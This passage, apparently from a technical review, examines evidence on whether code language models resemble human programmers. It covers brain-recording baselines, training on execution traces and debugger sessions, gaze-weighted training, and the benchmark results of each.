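Multiplying the model's number by 0.05 and adding 0.1 gives the brain activity exactly. But activity in the region might reflect effort, while the model's number reflects only the input's length. The person might be adding the odd numbers one at a time while the model guesses from the function's name. Anything that depends on the program's text, including its length, difficulty and tokens, can create a match like this.

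Some of the match between models and brain recordings may not depend on training. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, five on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. Parra then used these models and untrained networks with random weights to predict brain activity in people reading or listening to English. The table shows the average correlation over all layers for four sets of recordings.

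| Recordings | Untrained networks | Trained on code | Trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On every set, training on code left the score within 0.01 of an untrained network's. An untrained network scores 0.274, so the 0.266 in the second row is not evidence that learning to predict code makes a network resemble the brain. Probe scores also need to be compared with those of untrained networks. Training on stories clearly raised the score on the first two sets, so the method can detect an effect of training.

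These people were not reading code, so Parra's results can't show whether code models resemble programmers at work. They show that a brain score means little until researchers subtract the score of an untrained copy of the same network. In the 2022 study, the random token vectors provided part of this baseline. The correlations that Karas and colleagues report for writing need a similar one.

Even if only trained networks matched the brain recordings, this would not show whether the model or the brain uses the information they share. Researchers can test this in a model by intervening on its internal activity. In people, they can briefly disturb a brain region with magnetic pulses, but this is far too crude to change one value that a person has in mind.

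Timing also makes it hard to show that people and models go through similar steps. The 2022 study reduced the brain response to each program to one value per voxel, which contains no information about order. It could not have distinguished a person who worked through the loop from one who recognised the function at once, except by the regions' overall activity.

A more informative experiment would use programs that differ only in their intermediate states. `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])` and `sum_odd([5, 4, 3])` contain the same tokens, run for the same number of steps and return 8, but the running total is 3, 3 and 8 in the first and 5, 5 and 8 in the second. The sum of random token vectors is identical for both, so it could not predict any difference in brain activity between them. If a trained model's hidden states predicted that difference better than an untrained network's did, that would be much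 better evidence that people and models represent the same steps. But fMRI may be too slow to detect the difference, since most programmers can add 3 and 5 in less time than the scanner takes to record one image.

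## Training experiments with execution traces and human reading data

Researchers can also test what information a code model is missing by adding that information to its training data and seeing what improves. Source code doesn't record what happens when a program runs or how programmers read the code, so researchers have trained models on execution traces and on recordings of programmers' gaze. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and none is a current frontier model.

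### Turning a run into training text

Python can report each line as it runs, along with the values of the variables, and debuggers rely on this feature. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team used it to trace more than 120 million functions for Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model described in *CWM* (2025). For `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])`, the training text would contain the function and then a record like this one, shown here in a simpler layout:

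| Variables that have just changed | Line that runs next |
|---|---|
| numbers = [3, 4, 5] | `total = 0` |
| total = 0 | `for x in numbers:` |
| x = 3 | `if x % 2 == 1:` |
| none | `total += x` |
| total = 3 | `for x in numbers:` |
| x = 4 | `if x % 2 == 1:` |
| none | `for x in numbers:` |
| x = 5 | `if x % 2 == 1:` |
| none | `total += x` |
| total = 8 | `for x in numbers:` |
| none | `return total` |

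The record ends with the returned value, 8. The model learns from the record by predicting the next token, with the same loss L as before. Familiarity with such functions now helps less, because the model also has to predict values that depend on the list, such as the total of 3 after the first pass and 8 after the third.

Meta's team also had another language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite traces as explanations in ordinary English, which can skip repetitive passes of a loop. For standalone functions, they kept the 75 million explanations that gave the right final output, but an explanation with a wrong intermediate step could still pass that check. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) also worry that a student model fine-tuned on a teacher model's explanations may only learn to produce similar ones, because nothing in the training verifies the intermediate steps.

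### Gains on predicting outputs

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 Python functions. They trained separate versions to give the output at once or to write a trace first, then tested them on CRUXEval:

| What the model learned to write | Outputs right |
|---|---|
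| No further training | 37.8% |
| The output alone | 49.3% |
| All variables after every line | 78.7% |
| Only the variables that changed | 79.7% |
| One new state at a time, replacing the old one | 73.3% |

Models that wrote a trace scored about 30 points higher than models trained on outputs alone. But this comparison combines the effect of the training with the effect of being able to write out steps during the test. In another experiment, traces made up 10% of a general training mix, and the models apparently answered without writing one. Their score rose only from 36.4% to 38.8%, while the same share of plain outputs raised it to 41.8%. Most of the 30-point gain therefore probably depends on writing out the trace during the test.

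The version in the last row of the table is given only the current state, so its text does not grow as the program runs. The variables alone do not always determine the next step. In `sum_odd([4, 4])`, x is 4 and `total` is 0 after both passes, but the loop has to continue after the first and stop after the second. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues therefore also recorded how many iterations each loop had completed.

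On long runs this version did much better. Given a function that counts in binary, it correctly predicted the result for eight of nine inputs, compared with five for the version that listed all the changes so far. Its longest success took 14,055 correct predictions in a row. Nine inputs is a very small test, but luck can't explain that many correct predictions in a row. The model didn't complete the run on its own, though, because each prediction had to be fed back to it as the starting point for the next.

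### Models that respond to debugger commands

Programmers using a debugger rarely stop at every line. The models in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* predict the program state after a debugger command. "Step into" moves to the next line that runs, even if it is inside another function, while "step over" runs a function call and stops after it. "Step return" runs to the end of the current function, and a breakpoint stops the program at a chosen line. With a breakpoint at `return total`, the model would have to predict the total of 8 from the list [3, 4, 5] without writing anything in between.

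The researchers fine-tuned Code World Model on 50 billion tokens of such sessions, with commands chosen at random. The fine-tuned model predicted 77.9% of CRUXEval's outputs in a single jump to the end of the function, compared with 58.1% for the original model. This comparison overstates the benefit of the new training, because the original had not been trained on long jumps in its trace format. The original scored 66.6% when asked for the output with an ordinary prompt and no written steps.

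The gain over that fairer baseline is about 11 points, which suggests that training can improve what a model computes in its hidden states. However, Llama gained as much (from 37.8% to 49.3%) from training on outputs alone. The neural debugger's improvement may also have come from training on outputs, rather than from learning the intermediate steps.

The model predicted the next line reliably, and most of its errors were in the values of variables. Accuracy also fell as jumps skipped more of the program's execution, especially in the smaller models trained from scratch.

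### Where trace-trained models fail

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the errors of Meta's model, which predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly in these tests. For less than 1% of the programs, the trace ran out of space before the program finished. Strings were a bigger problem, making up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions.

Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. In the model's vocabulary, the characters `-.` form a single token when they stand alone, but in the string `a-.-.b` they combine with their neighbours into different tokens. When a model is asked to split the string at `-.`, the separator's token therefore doesn't appear in the tokenized string. A Python interpreter avoids this problem because it works with characters.

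A test with nested functions supports this account. The model got every program right when five functions on numbers, lists or other non-string data were nested, although there were only ten programs of each type. With string functions, accuracy fell from 75% for two functions to 25% for five. The model handled these functions correctly about 95% of the time on their own, so its accuracy for five would have been about 79% if errors were independent. Later steps must therefore be harder than earlier ones. Awkward tokens are a plausible cause, but the strings may also have become longer and stranger as more functions were applied.

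Long runs fail for a different reason. Rahmani used programs that reassign five variables on every line, similar to `a, b, c = b, c, a`. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because the model wrote the wrong next line and then correctly worked out what that line would do. When Rahmani supplied the right line each time, the model still got 90% of the final states right after 128 lines. If errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 1,200 steps.

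This seems to contradict the neural debugger's results, since it rarely got the next line wrong. The difference is probably due to the programs. An ordinary function has a few distinct lines, while Rahmani's programs have up to 128 that look nearly the same. It is easy to lose one's place among them without the exact record that an interpreter keeps.

The experiment also resembles the test of written reasoning that CoRE lacked, in which a researcher changes a trace and lets the model continue. Correcting the lines changed the states that followed, so this model uses the trace it writes.

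### Writing and repairing code

Training on traces does not reliably make models better at programming. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found no conclusive improvement on coding benchmarks. The model trained on their best data mix solved 58.5% of HumanEval's 164 exercises, compared with a baseline of 56.7%, a difference of three exercises.

In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) collected execution traces from programs in 14 languages. They had a language model add 15 to 25 print statements to each file to show what is happening, such as the new total after `total += x`. They ran every file three times and discarded about three quarters because the trace was empty or changed between runs. This left 1.3 million files, which they used in training a 3-billion-parameter model.

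Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, fine-tuned three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters to repair programs, with and without traces in five formats. The table compares their results for one model and one format, a line-by-line explanation in English, with those of the other experiments:

| Model | Tracing, without and with traces | Writing or repair, without and with traces |
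|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CRUXEval outputs: 36.4, 38.8 | HumanEval: 56.7, 58.5 |
| Meta's 8B model | CRUXEval outputs: 44.6, 73.9 | SWE-bench Verified: 18.6, 18.4 |
| CodeAlchemy 3B | TraceEval: 0.75, 12.10 | HumanEval: 42.7, 40.2; MBPP: 31.0, 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CRUXEval outputs: 56.6, 55.4 | Repair of MBPP programs: 39.2, 40.5 |

TraceEval is CodeAlchemy's own benchmark, which scores how much a predicted trace overlaps with the real one, out of 100. A model that has never seen CodeAlchemy's trace format can hardly score above zero, so much of the gain may come from learning the format. On CRUXEval's output-prediction task, which needs no special format, training on the same traces raised the score only from 38.5 to 40.8.

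CodeAlchemy's coding results are mixed. The HumanEval score fell, the MBPP score rose, and the score for writing Go rose from 17.8 to 53.6. The Go gain may not be reliable, because scores in some of the languages tested look unstable. The paper gives two Java scores, 23.0 and 0.0, for what seems to be the same model.

Models may fail to benefit from training on execution traces because they do not apply execution reasoning when looking for bugs. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* reports that 16 models hardly used execution reasoning in predicting, locating and repairing bugs.

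A correct trace may also not help. If a programmer wrongly thinks a task asks for the sum of the even numbers, the trace will show the program adding them as intended. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) uses this argument to explain why adding traces to prompts did not help models repair contest programs. The models solved 51.7% of 175 LiveCodeBench problems without a trace, 52.1% with one trace and 50.9% with all the traces. The traces did stop the models from resubmitting the same code.

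Two other studies found larger benefits. *NExT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) taught a model to reason about a trace it was given, as a programmer might talk through a run to find a bug. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues credit this method with improving repair. In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, however, NExT's trace format changed repair scores by between −1.6 and +1.3 points. The format may matter less than NExT's training, in which the model learned from its own reasoning.

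The clearest gain on a task other than tracing comes from *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*. Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of unknown inputs, so one run can cover many cases. Training on about 3,000 traces of bugs in C programs, combined with written reasoning during the test, raised Qwen3-8B's detection of property violations by more than 17 points. The traces may have helped because this task depends directly on what could happen at run time, but they may account for only part of the gain, since it also includes the effect of the written reasoning.

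### Adding gaze to a small transformer

*EyeTrans* tests whether human reading data can improve a model that names or summarises Java methods. The researchers recorded 27 programmers reading 162 methods and gave a small transformer the order in which each person's gaze jumped between parts of the code. The transformer had four encoder layers and represented each token with 32 numbers. The researchers replaced names and values with their types, so `x < 0` became a variable, a less-than sign and an integer.

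Each token starts with a vector E for its type and a vector H for its height in the syntax tree. Suppose a programmer's first jump in `sum_odd` is from the `if` back up to the `for`. The first jump has its own vector P, which changes both tokens:

E for `if` becomes E × (1 + r(P))

H for `for` becomes H × (1 + r(P))

Here r replaces negative numbers with zero, and the multiplication is number by number. Both tokens now share a factor, which should make it easier for an attention head to connect them.

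The researchers compared the network trained with gaze data to the same network without it. On one of the easier versions of the naming task, gaze raised the F1 score from 96.9 to 99.6. The largest relative gain, the 29.91% given in the paper's summary, was in precision, which gaze raised from 40.0 to 52.0 when the tokens were blurred with heavy noise. For written summaries, the largest relative gain was 6.39%, and it almost vanished when the researchers kept only the data from people who had written the best summaries.

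Better gaze data should have helped more, although this filter also removed over half of the examples. How the researchers built the dataset may be a bigger problem. They made 10,676 examples by shuffling the branches of the 162 syntax trees, and each shuffled copy kept the original gaze record. They seem to have split these examples at random between training and testing, which would put copies of the same method, with the same gaze record, in both sets.

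In that case the gaze record could work as a label for the method, even if it contained no information about what the code does. This would help explain why gaze was so useful when noise made the code hard to recognise. Attaching a fixed set of random jumps to each method would test this explanation, but the study did not include this control.

### Weighting tokens by gaze

*EyeMulator* uses the same recordings to change the training of six ordinary models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The models never receive gaze as input. Instead, the training loss counts some tokens more than others:

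loss = −Σ wᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

wᵢ = base + 1 / log(fᵢ + 2) + sᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often that kind of token occurs, so rare kinds get more weight, and sᵢ is the estimated chance that a programmer looks at the token. This chance is about 0.62 for tokens in loops, based on the published counts. Another term rewards the model for giving higher probability to tokens on an artificial reading path that imitates programmers' eye movements.

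The researchers compared each model with a copy that they had fine-tuned on the same task without gaze. These are the scores for three of the six models with all the training data:

| Model | Completing Java, without and with gaze | Translating Java to C#, without and with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.9%, 85.1% | 56.9%, 60.5% |
| Granite Code 2B | 73.4%, 77.3% | 55.5%, 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 79.9%, 99.7% | 57.2%, 62.1% |

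Scores rose in all 36 combinations of model, task and amount of data, including those for summaries. However, the researchers tried several training settings and reported a selected run for each combination, which weakens the result. The completion scores are also suspiciously high, with four of the six models reproducing more than 99% of the missing code exactly, although code can usually continue in several reasonable ways. Knowing where programmers look could hardly help a model predict which continuation the original code used, so something else in the training or the test is probably responsible.

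### Human reading or extra weight

Random weights are the best check on whether gaze itself matters. For completion with Llama 3.2 1B, the published scores correspond to these numbers of correct answers out of 1,318:

| Training | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1,080 |
| Random weights | 1,112 |
| Gaze weights without rarity or reading order | 1,107 |
| Full method | 1,122 |

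Random weights produced about three quarters of the gain. Weights based only on which kinds of token people look at did slightly worse than random ones. The full method's lead of ten completions over random weights could easily be due to chance. At least in this case, most of the benefit seems to come from changing the training, with little need for human data.

The same check shows a much larger advantage for gaze in two other models. DeepSeek-Coder translated 65.7% of the programs correctly with the full method and 52.4% with random weights. But in *EyeMulator*'s main results, that model scores 66.9% without gaze, so the two sets of scores must come from different set-ups. The larger gap is hard to interpret until somebody runs all the versions under the same conditions.

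The models also showed little sign of learning to read more like people. In a small check on Llama, the reported measures of where attention went changed by less than 0.001. The most direct test would have been whether the model's attention agreed better with programmers' gaze after training, but the paper does not report this.

### Training on rewritten programs

Adversarial training aims to stop a model from relying on names and layout. For each program p with the right answer y, a search finds the harmless rewrite that hurts the model most, and the model then trains on that version:

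minimise over the model's weights: Σ max L(p′, y)

where the maximum is over the allowed rewrites p′ of p. Srikant's search for the most damaging edits could supply the rewrites.

The model may learn to ignore only the edits it was trained on, as Risse and Böhme's vulnerability detectors did. *CodeAlchemy* shows a related risk of making code too uniform. A model trained on ordinary code solved 58.7% of MBPP's exercises, while one trained on code rewritten to follow style guides solved 5.6%. The second model had learned to write names such as `is_power_of_two`, but the tests called functions with names like `is_Power_Of_Two`.

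### The case for more human-like models

Meta's team argues that to master code, a model must learn what code does when it runs as well as what it looks like. Execution traces record that behavior directly, and the large gains on CRUXEval show that models can learn from them. The repair results support the team's argument much less strongly, since an agent gains little from learning to trace code unless it uses that skill while programming.

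A related proposal is to have models plan at several levels of detail, as programmers do when they work top down. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a version of Llama that could skip up to ten lines at a time, taking the jump with the highest confidence. This cut the average number of steps on CRUXEval from 8.3 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.8%. Accuracy was 70.3% when the jumps were chosen by a search that could check the right answers, so much of the loss came from choosing the wrong level of detail.

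Meta's team also gave Code World Model descriptions of functions that did not exist yet. The model first predicted a function's execution trace, then assembled the code from the lines in the trace. The team published only examples of this, so the success rate is unknown.

A more ambitious idea is to use separate networks for language and for simulating programs, since programmers' brains process code mainly outside the language system. A coding agent could write and discuss code with one network and use another, such as a neural debugger, to predict what the code would do. The debugger could also work backwards from a bad state to inputs that might have caused it. None of these studies compared such a pair with a single network of the same total size, and the brain may separate language from simulation for reasons that don't apply to a transformer.

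### The case that human likeness is unnecessary

The opposing view is that larger models, reinforcement learning and a real interpreter will be enough, without training on execution traces or human reading data. Reinforcement learning lets a model try many solutions and strengthens whatever led to success, such as passing tests. It doesn't require the model to follow the steps a person would take.

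Code World Model provides evidence for this view. Before reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, the model predicted 83.3% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly by reasoning in ordinary language and 87.3% by writing a full trace. Afterwards, the figures were 94.3% and 87.7%, although reasoning in ordinary language used more than twice as many tokens. The model had learned from traces before the reinforcement learning, so its reasoning may have drawn on them. Comparing it with a version trained without traces but given the same reinforcement learning would settle this, but Meta's team did not report that comparison.

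Scale also helps. The best general models of late 2025 correctly predicted about 99% of CRUXEval's original outputs, far more than any model in this section. But their developers don't publish the training data, so these models may also have been trained on traces.

The strongest opposing argument is that a real interpreter runs thousands of steps almost instantly without mixing up strings. But an interpreter needs code that runs, and much public code lacks the files or libraries it depends on. Meta's team had to build more than 35,000 working environments so that its models could execute real projects. A neural debugger could still simulate incomplete code, but its accuracy there is unknown because the published tests cover only programs that run.

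Meta's test with the 8-billion-parameter model compares the two approaches most directly, because every version had the same training budget. Adding traces didn't change the model's score on fixing real software faults. Then adding records of an agent editing files and running commands raised the score from 18.4% to 22.1%, or about 18 more of the 500 tasks.
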